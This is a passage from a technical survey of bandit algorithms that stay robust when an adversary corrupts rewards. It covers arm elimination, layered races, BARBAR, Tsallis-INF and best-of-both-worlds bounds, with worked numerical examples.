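|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 790 |
| 100 | 11,600 | 1,160 |
| 1,000 | 37,200 | 3,720 |
| 10,000 | 244,000 | 24,400 |

An attacker who actually applies 1,000 units of corruption can delay the decision until each arm has been tried about 50,000 times, but cannot reverse it. For large corruption budgets, the regret grows by a little over 2 per unit of corruption. This figure hardly depends on the gap Δ, because the extra term C∞/n falls below a fixed fraction of Δ after about C∞/Δ trials, each of which adds Δ to the regret.

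The algorithm pays this price even if nobody attacks, and it has to know C∞.

### A race between layers

Lykouris and colleagues avoid the extra regret of guarding against corruption that may not occur by running several copies of arm elimination in parallel. With two copies and a possible corruption of C∞, the algorithm uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ in each round and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary cannot foresee which copy will receive a reward, so the slow copy receives only about one unit of corruption on average. With probability 99% it receives at most ln(100) + 3, or about 7.6, which slightly wider confidence intervals can absorb. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

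If C∞ is unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). When one layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. If a layer has no arms left, the algorithm plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

Suppose an attacker sets all of A's rewards to zero at the start of a million-round run. Layer 1 receives half the rounds. After 548 trials of each arm, around round 2,200, it drops A and from then on plays only B. The attacker has spent about 1,300 and stops. These are the approximate figures for the first five layers, again without noise:

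| Layer | Share of rounds | False rewards from A | Round in which the layer drops B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 548 | never (drops A instead) |
| 2 | 1/4 | 274 | 106,000 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 137 | 190,000 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 68 | 355,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 34 | 685,000 |

Layer 2 has also recorded 274 failures of A, but its intervals are still too wide to drop A. As genuine rewards come in, A overtakes B, and layer 2 drops B around round 106,000. This also removes B from layer 1, leaving it empty, so the algorithm plays A whenever it picks layer 1. The slower layers continue to test B for a while.

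The clean regret of this run is about 11,500, compared with almost 100,000 for plain elimination. To mislead layer 2 as well, the attack would have had to continue until about round 4,400, and each further layer doubles the corruption needed. However, the layers also increase the regret without an attack from 790 to about 6,700, because each layer has to identify B as worse separately.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the layered race is at most of order

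Σ [(K C∞ log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ] × log(KT/δ)

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The corruption is multiplied by K and divided by the gaps. The proof waits for the first layer that is slow enough to be safe whatever the attacker does, with 2^ℓ above C∞. For a corruption of 1,300 this is layer 11, which would need about 42 million rounds to drop B. Until then, the proof has to allow for faster layers playing B every time. The factor K comes in because the safe layer divides its trials among up to K arms, while a misled layer may play a single bad one. Without its constant, the bound for the example is about 9.5 million, so it says nothing about a run of a million rounds, in which layer 2 corrected the error early.

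### Never dropping an arm for good

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the layers with one algorithm that never eliminates anything. BARBAR (the name stands for "Bad Arms get Recourse") works in epochs and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, which starts at 1. In each epoch:

1. BARBAR plans λ/(estimated gap)² trials for each arm, where λ is a constant times ln((K/δ) log T). The epoch's length N is the sum of these numbers.
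2. In each round it draws an arm at random, in proportion to the planned trials.
3. At the end, it computes each arm's average from this epoch alone and derives new gap estimates. In epoch m, no estimate may fall below 2^(−m).

An arm that looks bad gets few trials but is never dropped, so its estimate can recover. Old data, corrupted or not, affects later epochs only through the gap estimates.

Suppose an adversary corrupts the rewards by a total of C in an epoch of N rounds. The adversary acts before BARBAR draws an arm, so an arm played in a fraction q of the rounds receives about qC of this corruption, spread over qN plays. Its average reward therefore moves by about C/N, however rarely BARBAR plays it. This can hide a gap Δ only if Δ is at most about C/N. In the next epoch, BARBAR may then play the bad arm up to about 4N times and lose 4NΔ, which is at most about 4C. A smaller gap is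 easier to hide, but each play of the bad arm then loses less reward. These effects cancel, so the corruption term does not depend on the gap.

The damage also fades. From one epoch to the next, the influence of an old error on the gap estimates shrinks by a factor of eight, while the most trials that BARBAR may give an arm grow only fourfold, so the possible loss halves each time. Each of the K − 1 inferior arms can cost order C in this way, and the total regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order

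K C∞ + Σ (log T / Δ) × log((K/δ) log T)

Corruption now adds a term to the regret bound. With ten arms (K) and a million rounds (T), worst-case regret stays of order √(KT) for up to about 316 units of corruption, whereas the bound for the layered race worsens with the first few units.

Gupta and colleagues set λ to 1,024 times the logarithm, which is about 10,600 for arms A and B. With that value, BARBAR would still play A and B equally often after a million rounds. Anyone using it on such a horizon would have to choose a much smaller λ, and the proof would no longer apply.

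### Removing the factor K

BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its bound. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The attacker sets the good arm's rewards to 0 for one epoch of N rounds. All arms then look equally good, so BARBAR assigns each about 4N trials. With ten arms, corruption totaling N makes it lose about 36N in reward.

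They could remove the factor under extra assumptions, for instance if the algorithm knows C∞, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean, and left the general case open. Xu and Li (2021), in *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, found a small change that is enough. In their version, no gap estimate may fall below half its previous value, so an arm's trials can at most quadruple from one epoch to the next. An inferior arm that had qN trials in the corrupted epoch now has at most 4qN in the next one and costs about 4qC. The fractions q add up to 1, so all arms together cost order C instead of order C each. The algorithm also gives the arm that currently looks best some additional trials. Its average regret is of order

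C∞ + Σ log T × log(KT) / Δ

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, reach nearly the same bound with BARBAT, an algorithm that fixes the length of every epoch in advance. An attacker can no longer stretch an epoch, and BARBAT gives all spare rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. Hu and Chen present this as the answer to the open question, although Xu and Li had a bound of the same kind four years earlier. BARBAT is mainly more convenient, because it does not need T as an input and its fixed schedule lets several machines share the work of an epoch and pool their results at the end.

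All these bounds contain log² T where UCB has log T. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, remove one of the logarithms with an existing algorithm called SAMBA, which stores only each arm's current probability. A reward from the leading arm slightly lowers the other probabilities, and a reward from another arm raises that arm's probability. A false reward therefore changes the probabilities only once, and a number of rounds proportional to its size is enough to undo the change. The average regret is of order K log T/Δ + C∞/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, so for small gaps the corruption term is worse than Xu and Li's. SAMBA also needs a step size below Δ/(μ − Δ), where μ is the best arm's mean. For arms A and B this limit is 0.2, but a site that does not know the gap cannot calculate the limit.

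The second logarithm may be avoidable for some kinds of guarantee but not others. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who learns which price to charge. It proves that no algorithm that isn't given C∞ can keep its regret to order C∞ plus a term smaller than log² T with probability 1 − 1/T. SAMBA's bound is for average regret, so the two results are compatible even if the pricing result carries over to bandits.

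An additive corruption term has since become standard for such algorithms, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). If the attacker sees the chosen arm before corrupting the reward, the corruption term is again multiplied by K. Wang and colleagues obtain a regret bound of K log T/Δ + KC for stochastic rewards if the algorithm knows the corruption budget C.

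### How much an algorithm must lose

No algorithm, even one that knows C∞, can avoid a loss proportional to C∞ when loss is measured on the clean rewards. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C∞ rounds. The algorithm can only guess which arm is better during those rounds, so it loses about C∞/2.

On observed rewards this argument fails, because the two arms really are equal in those rounds. Lykouris and colleagues prove a different lower bound for that case. It applies to any algorithm whose pseudo-regret is at most of order log T/Δ on every stochastic problem with two arms:

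1. Let arm 1 have a mean of 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 a mean of 1/2. The algorithm can afford only about log T/Δ² trials of arm 1.
2. Divide the rounds into stretches, each twice as long as everything before it. There are about log T of them, so in at least one, from round C to round 3C, the algorithm tries arm 1 only a constant number of times on average.
3. Now let arm 1's true mean be 1/2 + Δ, and let the adversary disguise it as 1/2 − Δ for the first C rounds. After that, all rewards are genuine.
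4. The few rewards that the algorithm sees from arm 1 between rounds C and 3C may by chance look like those of the bad arm. It then keeps playing arm 2 and loses about 2ΔC.
5. In the first C rounds it can have gained at most about ΔC on arm 1, since arm 2 was the better arm on the observed rewards. About ΔC of regret remains.

For a fixed gap, the regret is thus of order C with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. This result concerns the regret of single runs, measured on the observed rewards. It does not cover pseudo-regret, where runs with negative regret may offset the bad ones, and the Tsallis-INF algorithm in the next section achieves pseudo-regret that grows only with √C∞. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a matching lower bound of order √(C∞/Δ). Its adversary uses nearly ΔT/2 of corruption to shrink the gap to order 1/√T, which makes regret of order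 √T inevitable.

The probability in step 4 may not shrink, but it can be extremely small. For UCB1 and a gap of 0.1, the proof's lower bound on it is less than 10⁻⁶⁰. The result therefore settles the order of growth but is little help in judging the danger to a particular site. UCB1 is far more fragile than this bound suggests, since the attack that removed 125 units of reward caused a regret of 100,000.

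The bound extends to algorithms whose stochastic regret is of order log^(1+α) T with α below 1, but not to those with regret of order log² T. Gupta and colleagues point out that it might therefore not apply to an algorithm that does slightly worse than UCB on genuine rewards.

They also argue that observed rewards are the wrong measure when there is fraud, because a site earns nothing from a fake click. For example, suppose the good arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the adversary swaps them in a random half of a million rounds. EXP3 then plays both arms about equally often. Compared with always playing the good arm, it loses about 250,000 in the genuine rounds and gains about 250,000 in the swapped ones, so its observed regret is close to zero. Its clean regret is about 500,000, as large as the corruption.

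### Whether a budget describes fraud

A fixed total amount of corruption is a suitable model when the corruption eventually stops, such as when a rival pays for 500 reviews or building work spoils a restaurant's ratings for a month. Algorithms that don't need to know C∞ in advance are useful here because their regret bounds depend on the amount of corruption that actually occurs.

When click fraud is part of the regular traffic, as it often is, the total corruption grows with T. Suppose articles A and B have click rates of 5% and 4%, and bots account for 1% of visits. If the bots always click on B and never on A, the observed rates are 4.95% for A and 4.96% for B, so B looks better. Over a million visits, the corruption is up to 10,000. The site would lose the same number of clicks by always showing B, so a regret bound of order C∞ gives no useful guarantee.

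Gupta and colleagues separately treat the case where an adversary can corrupt each round independently with a fixed probability η. Every arm's apparent mean then moves by at most η, and ordinary elimination has regret of order ηT plus the usual logarithmic term. The algorithm can still detect gaps between arms' means larger than 2η, but it may miss smaller ones.

This reasoning fails if a single false reward can be arbitrarily large. In *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020) let the adversary attack each round with probability ρ and add any number to the reward, which can depend on the arm. Such attacks can shift an arm's average reward by any amount, but they have a limited effect on its median. If a share s < 1/2 of an arm's rewards is false, the median stays between the 1/2 − s and 1/2 + s quantiles of the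 genuine rewards, however extreme the false values are.

Replacing the average in UCB with the median is not enough. If the first reward from the best arm is hugely negative, so is its median, and UCB never tries the arm again. Guan and colleagues therefore force a number of trials of every arm that grows with log t. They prove regret of order log T if ρ stays below a threshold, which for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ is

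Φ(Δ/(4σ)) − 1/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The threshold is about 19% for a gap of 2σ, 10% for a gap of σ and only 1% for a gap of σ/10. Below it, the number of attacks may grow in proportion to T, and their size has no limit.

The simulations used ten arms with means of 2, 4 and so on up to 20, σ = 1, and false amounts of up to 1,800. Over 100,000 rounds, regret grew logarithmically for the median-based UCB and a median-based ε-greedy, but linearly for UCB, EXP3 and a version of the median-based UCB without forced trials. This held at an attack rate of 12.5% and also at 30%, well above the proven threshold, so that threshold is probably lower than necessary. In a test on real radios choosing among five channels under a jammer, the method settled on the best channel within 2,000 rounds.

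Jamming fits this model better than fraud does. The proof requires attacks to occur at random, so that they rarely make up most of an arm's rewards, but fake reviews tend to come in bursts. Medians also don't work for clicks, because an article with a click rate of 5% and one with a rate of 4% both have a median reward of 0.

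## Algorithms that suit both stochastic and adversarial rewards

The algorithms in the previous section rely on most rewards being genuine draws from fixed distributions. If they are not, C∞ can be of order T, and the algorithms' regret bounds become useless. EXP3's bound always holds, but EXP3 does little better when the rewards are stochastic. A *best of both worlds* algorithm has near-optimal regret in both the stochastic and adversarial cases, with no advance information about which one applies. Its regret is about log T / Δ for each inferior arm if the rewards are stochastic, and about √(KT) if they are not.

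Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins posed this problem in 2012. Researchers first tried either treating the rewards as stochastic until the data contradicted this, or modifying an adversarial algorithm to learn faster from easy data.

### Switching when a test fails

Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm, SAO, took the first route and had stochastic regret of order log² T. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) reduced this to log T with an algorithm called SAPO. It works like arm elimination, but it draws arms at random and keeps checking whether the rewards still look stochastic. SAPO switches to EXP3.P for the remaining rounds if an arm's importance-weighted average leaves the range established in earlier rounds, or if the algorithm's total reward falls too far below what the best arm should have earned.

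Arms that look inferior are the hardest to check, because SAPO can try such an arm only about log T / Δ² times but must detect whether it improves. SAPO tests the arm in phases. After each phase without an alarm, it doubles the phase length and chooses the arm half as often, so every phase contains on the order of 1/Δ² trials. That is too few for a reliable test, and each phase has a fixed chance of a false alarm. SAPO therefore switches only after a number of alarms proportional to log T, which makes a switch very unlikely when the rewards are stochastic.

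SAPO's pseudo-regret is of order log T / Δ per inferior arm on stochastic rewards and √(KT log T) on arbitrary ones. However, SAPO needs to know T, and once it switches to EXP3.P it never switches back, even if a disturbance ends after a week and the rewards are stochastic again.

### Making EXP3 learn faster

Yevgeny Seldin and Slivkins took the second route in 2014 with EXP3++, which adds some exploration to EXP3 and uses it to estimate the gaps. Zimmert and Seldin explain why the gaps are hard to estimate. To have logarithmic regret, an algorithm should choose an inferior arm with probability of about 1/(Δ²t) in round t. At such low probabilities, importance weighting makes the estimated losses very noisy. After a million rounds with a gap of 0.1, the arms' total losses differ by 100,000, but the random error in the estimated difference can be about 70,000.

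EXP3++ therefore had to explore more, and its stochastic regret was of order log³ T. Seldin and Gábor Lugosi later reduced this to log² T by estimating the gaps from the losses without importance weighting.

EXP3++ also tolerates a kind of manipulation that the bounds in the previous section do not cover well. With two arms and a gap of Δ between them, an adversary may have changed up to tΔ/4 of each arm's rewards by round t. These changes can at most halve the gap, and the regret stays roughly logarithmic. If the gap is 0.1, the adversary can change 2.5% of each arm's rewards throughout the game, so the total corruption grows in proportion to T. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove the same for their own algorithm.

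### The square-root penalty of Tsallis-INF

That algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves both optimal rates without any tests or added exploration. It is a follow-the-regularized-leader method, and it takes its name from the Tsallis entropy, a family of measures of how spread out a distribution is. In each round it chooses the arm probabilities that minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ L̂ᵢ − (4/ηₜ) Σᵢ √pᵢ

Here L̂ᵢ is the total estimated loss of arm i so far, and ηₜ is the learning rate. The second term favours spreading the probabilities, because Σ √pᵢ is 1 if one arm has all the probability and √K if all K arms are equally likely. EXP3 minimises a similar expression with Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ in place of the square roots.

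At the minimum, moving a little probability from one arm to another makes no difference. The derivative L̂ᵢ − 2/(ηₜ√pᵢ) must therefore have the same value x for every arm, which gives

pᵢ = 4 / (ηₜ(L̂ᵢ − x))²

The number x has to make the probabilities add up to 1, and a standard numerical method finds it in a few steps.

In the basic version, ηₜ = 2/√t. For two arms A and B, subtracting one condition from the other removes x:

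1/√p(B) − 1/√p(A) = (L̂(B) − L̂(A)) / √t

Suppose B is worse by 0.1 per round and the estimates are exact. The right-hand side is then 0.1√t, which equals 10 after 10,000 rounds and gives p(B) = 0.83%. The table compares the probability of choosing B with that under two versions of EXP3, one with the learning rate recommended for a million rounds and one with the falling rate for an unknown horizon.

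| Round | Tsallis-INF | EXP3, fixed rate | EXP3, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 49.8% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 47.9% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.83% | 30.3% | 0.28% |
| 100,000 | 0.094% | 0.024% | 0.0000008% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0098% | about 10⁻³⁶ | about 10⁻²⁶ |

Tsallis-INF's probability of choosing B approaches 1/(Δ²t), the rate needed for logarithmic regret. EXP3's probability falls exponentially in both versions. With the fixed learning rate, it stays too high for tens of thousands of rounds, then becomes so low that EXP3 would almost never try B again. If EXP3 had settled on the wrong arm, it would take a long time to detect the error.

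The square root is the only power that works this way. Zimmert and Seldin find that for any other power, each arm's penalty would have to depend on its gap, which the algorithm does not know. EXP3 and BROAD, an algorithm with a logarithmic penalty, correspond to the two ends of the Tsallis family.

### What Tsallis-INF guarantees

On any sequence of rewards, the pseudo-regret of the basic version is at most 4√(KT) + 1. If the rewards are stochastic and there is only one best arm, it is also at most

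Σ (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ

plus smaller terms, where the sum runs over the inferior arms. For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the complete bounds are 5,658 and 747. UCB1's stochastic bound in this example is 1,106, and it has no useful bound for arbitrary rewards. EXP3's bound is 1,665 for all rewards.

A second version replaces the usual loss estimates with less noisy ones. Once an arm's probability is not too small, the algorithm estimates how far its loss lies from 1/2:

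ℓ̂ = 1/2 + (ℓ − 1/2)/p for the drawn arm, and 1/2 for the others

This estimate is still right on average, but the number divided by p is now at most 1/2 instead of 1. The leading term of the regret bound falls to 2√(KT) on arbitrary rewards and to ln T / Δ per inferior arm on stochastic rewards. The stochastic term is within a factor of two of Lai and Robbins's lower bound when the mean rewards are close to 1/2. For a hundred arms and a million rounds, the full bound on arbitrary rewards is about 33,800, compared with 42,900 for EXP3 with an unknown horizon. With two arms, EXP3's bound is smaller than Tsallis-INF's, because the factor √(ln K) that Tsallis-INF removes is then less than 1.

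### How one algorithm gets both rates

The proof limits the pseudo-regret R from above and from below in terms of the same probabilities. The upper limit comes from the analysis of follow-the-regularized-leader. In EXP3's proof, every arm adds up to p × 1/p = 1 to the bound in each round, however rarely EXP3 chooses it. With the square-root penalty, the weight is p^(3/2) instead of p, so an arm adds only p^(3/2) × 1/p = √p. The gradual fall in the learning rate adds another term of the same form. Together they give, up to a small constant,

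R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ 2√(p(i, t)/t)

where p(i, t) is the average probability of arm i in round t. This holds for any rewards. The square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, so R is at most about 4√(KT).

For stochastic rewards, the proof goes on as follows, with smaller terms left out:

1. The best arm drops out of the upper limit. A finer calculation replaces its √p with √p × (1 − p), which is at most 1 − p, the total probability of the other arms. This leaves R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ 2√(p(i, t)/t), now summed over the inferior arms only.
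2. Each choice of an inferior arm costs its gap, so R = Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢ p(i, t).
3. Write R as 2R − R, and use the first line for 2R and the second for R. Then R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ [4√(p(i, t)/t) − Δᵢ p(i, t)].
4. Whatever the probability, the bracket is at most 4/(Δᵢt). It reaches this value at p = 4/(Δᵢ²t).
5. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so R is at most about Σᵢ 4 ln T / Δᵢ.

Zimmert and Seldin call this the *self-bounding* property of the regret. Suppose Tsallis-INF chose an arm with a gap of 0.1 half the time for a million rounds. Its regret would be 50,000 by the second line, but at most about 2,800 by the first. Both lines can hold only if the probability of choosing the inferior arm falls quickly. The algorithm never has to estimate a gap or decide whether the rewards are stochastic, because this reasoning is used only in the proof.

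The second line requires the gaps between the arms' means to stay constant, but the means themselves can change. The bound therefore also covers the test in which all the means rise and fall together. In that test, UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, and Tsallis-INF clearly had the lowest regret.

The same situation arises in *dueling bandits*, where the learner picks two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. One solution is to have two bandit algorithms pick one arm each and count a win as a reward. If one algorithm picks a stronger arm, all the other's arms become less likely to win. When an arm's chance of winning depends on the difference in strength, these chances all fall by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. Two copies of Tsallis-INF then have logarithmic regret.

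In the tests with fixed means, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates. The basic version of Tsallis-INF came third. UCB1, EXP3 and EXP3++ came next, with about equal regret, and BROAD did so badly that Zimmert and Seldin rule it out for practical use. In these tests, protection against arbitrary rewards thus added little regret compared with Thompson sampling and none compared with UCB1.

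### Adding corruption to the argument

If an attacker alters stochastic rewards before the draw, only the second line changes. Observed and clean regret differ by at most 2C∞, so the regret on the observed rewards satisfies

R ≥ Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢ p(i, t) − 2C∞

The proof now subtracts only a fraction λ of this lower limit, where λ lies between 0 and 1. For one inferior arm, the same steps give

R ≤ 4 ln T / (λΔ) + 2λC∞

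If C∞ is small, λ = 1 is the best choice, and the corruption adds at most 2C∞. If C∞ is large, λ = √(2 ln T / (ΔC∞)) makes the two terms equal, and R is at most about 5.7√(C∞ ln T / Δ). The algorithm does not use λ or C∞.

The table shows the complete bounds for two arms with a gap of 0.1.

| Rounds | Tsallis-INF, C∞ = 0 | Tsallis-INF, C∞ = 1,000 | EXP3, any C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 747 | 2,401 | 1,665 |
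| 100,000,000 | 950 | 2,716 | 16,651 |

With 1,000 units of corruption, EXP3's regret bound is lower than Tsallis-INF's over a million rounds, but about six times as high over a hundred million.

The timing of the corruption also matters. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, points out that if the attacker sees the chosen arm before altering the loss, the altered loss depends on that choice. The algorithm's average loss in a round then no longer equals the sum of the arms' losses weighted by their probabilities, an equality the proof needs.

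### Why √C∞ does not contradict the linear lower bounds

The previous section gave two lower bounds that are linear in C∞, which seems to rule out a bound of order √C∞. The results measure regret differently:

| Result | Rewards used | Kind of regret | Growth with C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for Tsallis-INF | observed | pseudo-regret | √C∞ |
| Lower bound from two arms that the attacker makes look identical | clean | average | C∞ |
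| Lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues | observed | single runs | C∞ |

The argument behind the second row works only for clean rewards, as the previous section explained.

The regret of order C∞ in the third row comes from runs where the algorithm fails to detect that the attacker has stopped disguising the best arm. On runs where it detects this in time, it collects the higher observed rewards both before and after the change, so it beats every fixed arm and has negative regret. Pseudo-regret averages over both kinds of run.

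A bound on observed regret also gives one on clean regret, at most 2C∞ higher. Ito uses the fact that √(ab) is never more than (a + b)/2, which gives

√(C∞ × log T / Δ) ≤ (C∞ + log T / Δ)/2

A bound of order √C∞ on observed regret therefore implies a bound of order C∞ + log T / Δ on clean regret. The reverse does not follow, so the √C∞ bound is the stronger result. It also has one fewer logarithm than Xu and Li's bound on clean regret.

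The √C∞ rate is relevant when an attacker actually slows down a sender's network. For a site that receives false click reports, clean regret matters, and Tsallis-INF's guarantee for it is linear in C∞, like every other algorithm's. With 1,000 units of corruption over a million rounds, the bound on clean regret is about 4,400.

Ito also proves that no algorithm can improve on √C∞ by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof uses an attack that shrinks the gaps, as in the √(C∞/Δ) lower bound in the previous section, and forces regret of order √(KC∞/Δ) with K arms. If the learner sees the losses of all N options after each round, exponential weights with a decreasing learning rate has regret of order log N / Δ + √(C∞ log N / Δ), which Ito shows is optimal up to a constant factor.

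### A sharper bound, and more than one best arm

The bound proved above is slightly loose. In the fourth step, the bracket is largest at p = 4/(Δ²t), but with a gap of 0.1 this exceeds 1 for roughly the first 400 rounds, which is impossible for a probability. Masoudian and Seldin (2021) obtain sharper bounds for the same algorithm in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*. With two arms, log(TΔ²) replaces log T in the main stochastic term. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is 9.2 instead of 13.8.

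The improvement is greater when there is a lot of corruption. The corruption term becomes about

√((C∞/Δ) × log(TΔ/C∞))

for two arms. With 1,000 units of corruption, the logarithm is 4.6 instead of 13.8, so the term shrinks by about 40%. As C∞ approaches ΔT, the logarithm stops mattering and the bound is of order √T, like the bound for arbitrary rewards. Masoudian and Seldin derive the whole range from a single optimisation problem. Their method also works for any other algorithm whose regret has an upper limit of the same square-root form.

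Both analyses assume that only one arm is best before any corruption. The first step of the proof can remove only one arm from the upper limit. If two arms tied for best, one would remain, and because its gap is zero, the lower limit would contain no term to offset its square root. The proof would then show only that regret grows no faster than √T.

This problem is in the proof, not the algorithm. Zimmert and Seldin tested one arm with a mean loss of 9/16 alongside a growing number of best arms, each with a mean loss of 7/16. Over 1,000 runs, adding best arms did not increase the regret. Ito reports that another of his 2021 papers removes the assumption of a single best arm, with similar bounds in which the sum runs over all arms with a positive gap.

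### What no algorithm can combine

Tsallis-INF's bounds are for pseudo-regret. Auer and Chiang prove that an algorithm with logarithmic stochastic regret cannot also guarantee regret of order √T on single runs, even if an oblivious adversary sets the rewards. If an algorithm's stochastic pseudo-regret is at most of order (log T)^β for some β below 2, then for large T some reward sequence causes regret of order T^0.9 with a probability of at least order T^(−0.1). The result also holds with the regret exponent arbitrarily close to 1 and the probability exponent arbitrarily close to 0.

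Their proof works with two arms. Arm 1 always gives 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise.

1. Divide the game into about log T phases, each three times as long as the one before, starting with a length of T^0.9.
2. The algorithm can afford only about (log T)^β trials of arm 2 in total, so in some phase it makes only about (log T)^(β−1).
3. From the start of that phase, raise arm 2's probability to 5/8, which makes it the better arm overall.
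4. With so few trials, the chance of missing the change for the whole phase is at least about e^(−c(log T)^(β−1)) for some constant c. Because β − 1 is less than 1, this shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/T.
5. If the algorithm misses the change, it loses 1/8 per round for the whole phase. The earlier phases, in which arm 1 was better, are together at most half as long and cannot make up for this.

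When the algorithm notices the change, it may earn more than it would by always playing either arm, and these runs can offset the bad ones in the pseudo-regret. An adaptive adversary can prevent this by lowering arm 2's probability to 3/8 again as soon as the algorithm has tried the arm often enough to notice. The algorithm then gains almost nothing on the good runs and still has high regret on the bad ones, so its expected regret is of order T^0.8 with the same exponents, far above √T.

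The threshold of β = 2 is tight, because SAO has stochastic pseudo-regret of order log² T and, with high probability, adversarial regret of about √T, up to logarithmic factors. An operator who needs the adversarial guarantee to hold in single runs, not just on average, therefore has to accept an extra factor of log T in the stochastic pseudo-regret.

### Finding the best arm

In some bandit problems, the aim is only to name the best arm after T rounds, and the rewards collected along the way do not matter. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026), first published in 2018, studies this problem. A computer has since checked its main theorems. An oblivious adversary fixes the rewards in advance. The best arm is the one with the highest total of observed rewards, so the goal is not to find the arm that would have been best without manipulation.

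For arbitrary rewards, choosing each arm with equal probability in every round is close to optimal. If the rewards are stochastic, this wastes many rounds, because a learner could soon concentrate on the leading arms. Three quantities measure how many rounds a reliable answer takes, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Let Δ(k) be the gap of the k-th best arm, and set Δ(1) = Δ(2), the smallest gap.

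| Learner | Rounds needed | Example with 200 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for stochastic rewards only | largest k/Δ(k)² | 20,000 |
| Robust learner on stochastic rewards, lower limit | largest k/(Δ(1)Δ(k)) | 200,000 |
| Uniform choice | K/Δ(1)² | 2,000,000 |

In the example, the smallest gap is 0.01 and the gaps grow with the square root of the arm's rank, up to 0.1. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that if a learner's error on stochastic problems falls much faster than the middle row allows, there is a fixed reward sequence on which the learner returns the wrong arm with probability at least 1/16.

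The proof compares two environments. In the first, an arm that the learner seldom tries is the best throughout. In the second, this arm gives lower rewards for an opening period and then behaves as in the first. The opening period is long enough for another arm to have the higher total reward, but short enough that the learner sees few of the seldom-tried arm's rewards during it. A learner that is almost never wrong in the first environment must therefore often be wrong in the second.

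With other gaps, this penalty can disappear. If all the gaps are equal, all three quantities are the same, and choosing arms uniformly is good enough in both settings. If the gaps grow in proportion to rank, the first two quantities are equal, but uniform choice is far worse.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a simple algorithm, P1, that nearly reaches the limit. It ranks the arms by their importance-weighted totals and chooses the kth-ranked arm with probability proportional to 1/k. With 200 arms, the current leader gets 17% of the rounds and the last arm gets 0.085%, about a sixth of its share under uniform choice. On arbitrary rewards, P1 therefore needs only about log K times as many rounds as uniform choice.

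### Linear bandits

When arms share one coefficient vector, trying one arm also gives information about the others. The right measure of a stochastic problem's difficulty is then c*, the lowest regret, per unit of log T, at which a learner can gather enough information to rule out every inferior arm. It depends on more than the gaps and can be much smaller than 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (November 2026) illustrates this with three arms:

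| Arm | Features | Average loss with θ = (Δ/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, 0) | −Δ/2 |
| Second | (1, 0) | Δ/2 |
| Third | (0, 1) | 1/2 |

The first two arms have opposite losses, so a learner can learn everything about the second by playing only the first. It incurs regret only from occasional trials of the third arm, which is easy to recognise as bad. For a gap Δ of 0.01, c* is about 4, while 1/Δ is 100. Over a million rounds, this makes the stochastic rate about 55 instead of 1,382.

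Earlier best-of-both-worlds methods based purely on follow-the-regularized-leader had regret that grew with 1/Δ. A detect-and-switch algorithm came close to c* log T, but with an extra factor of log(KT). The new algorithm, IA-FTRL, has regret of order c* log K × log T on stochastic rewards and √(dT log K) on arbitrary ones, where d is the number of features.

IA-FTRL first computes arm probabilities with the same entropy penalty as EXP3. It then decides how to explore by solving a second optimisation problem, which minimises the estimated regret from exploration subject to limits on the errors in the loss estimates. The limits are tight for arms close to the apparent best and loose for arms far behind, so the algorithm wastes few rounds on clearly bad arms. One of its settings is a constant of more than eight billion, so the result establishes the rate but does not yet give a practical method.

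A low c* helps less under corruption. In the three-arm example, shrinking the gap Δ between the first two arms forces regret of order √(C∞/Δ), as long as this is below √T, even though the learner observes both arms at once. Analogy with the bound for separate arms would suggest a corruption term of order √(c*C∞). With a gap of 0.01 and 5,000 units of corruption over a million rounds, √(C∞/Δ) is about 707, while √(c*C∞) is only 141. IA-FTRL's corruption term grows with √C∞ and Δ^(−129/256), which is slightly worse than the Δ^(−1/2) in the lower bound. All these figures are for pseudo-regret on the observed losses, and the analysis assumes a single best arm.

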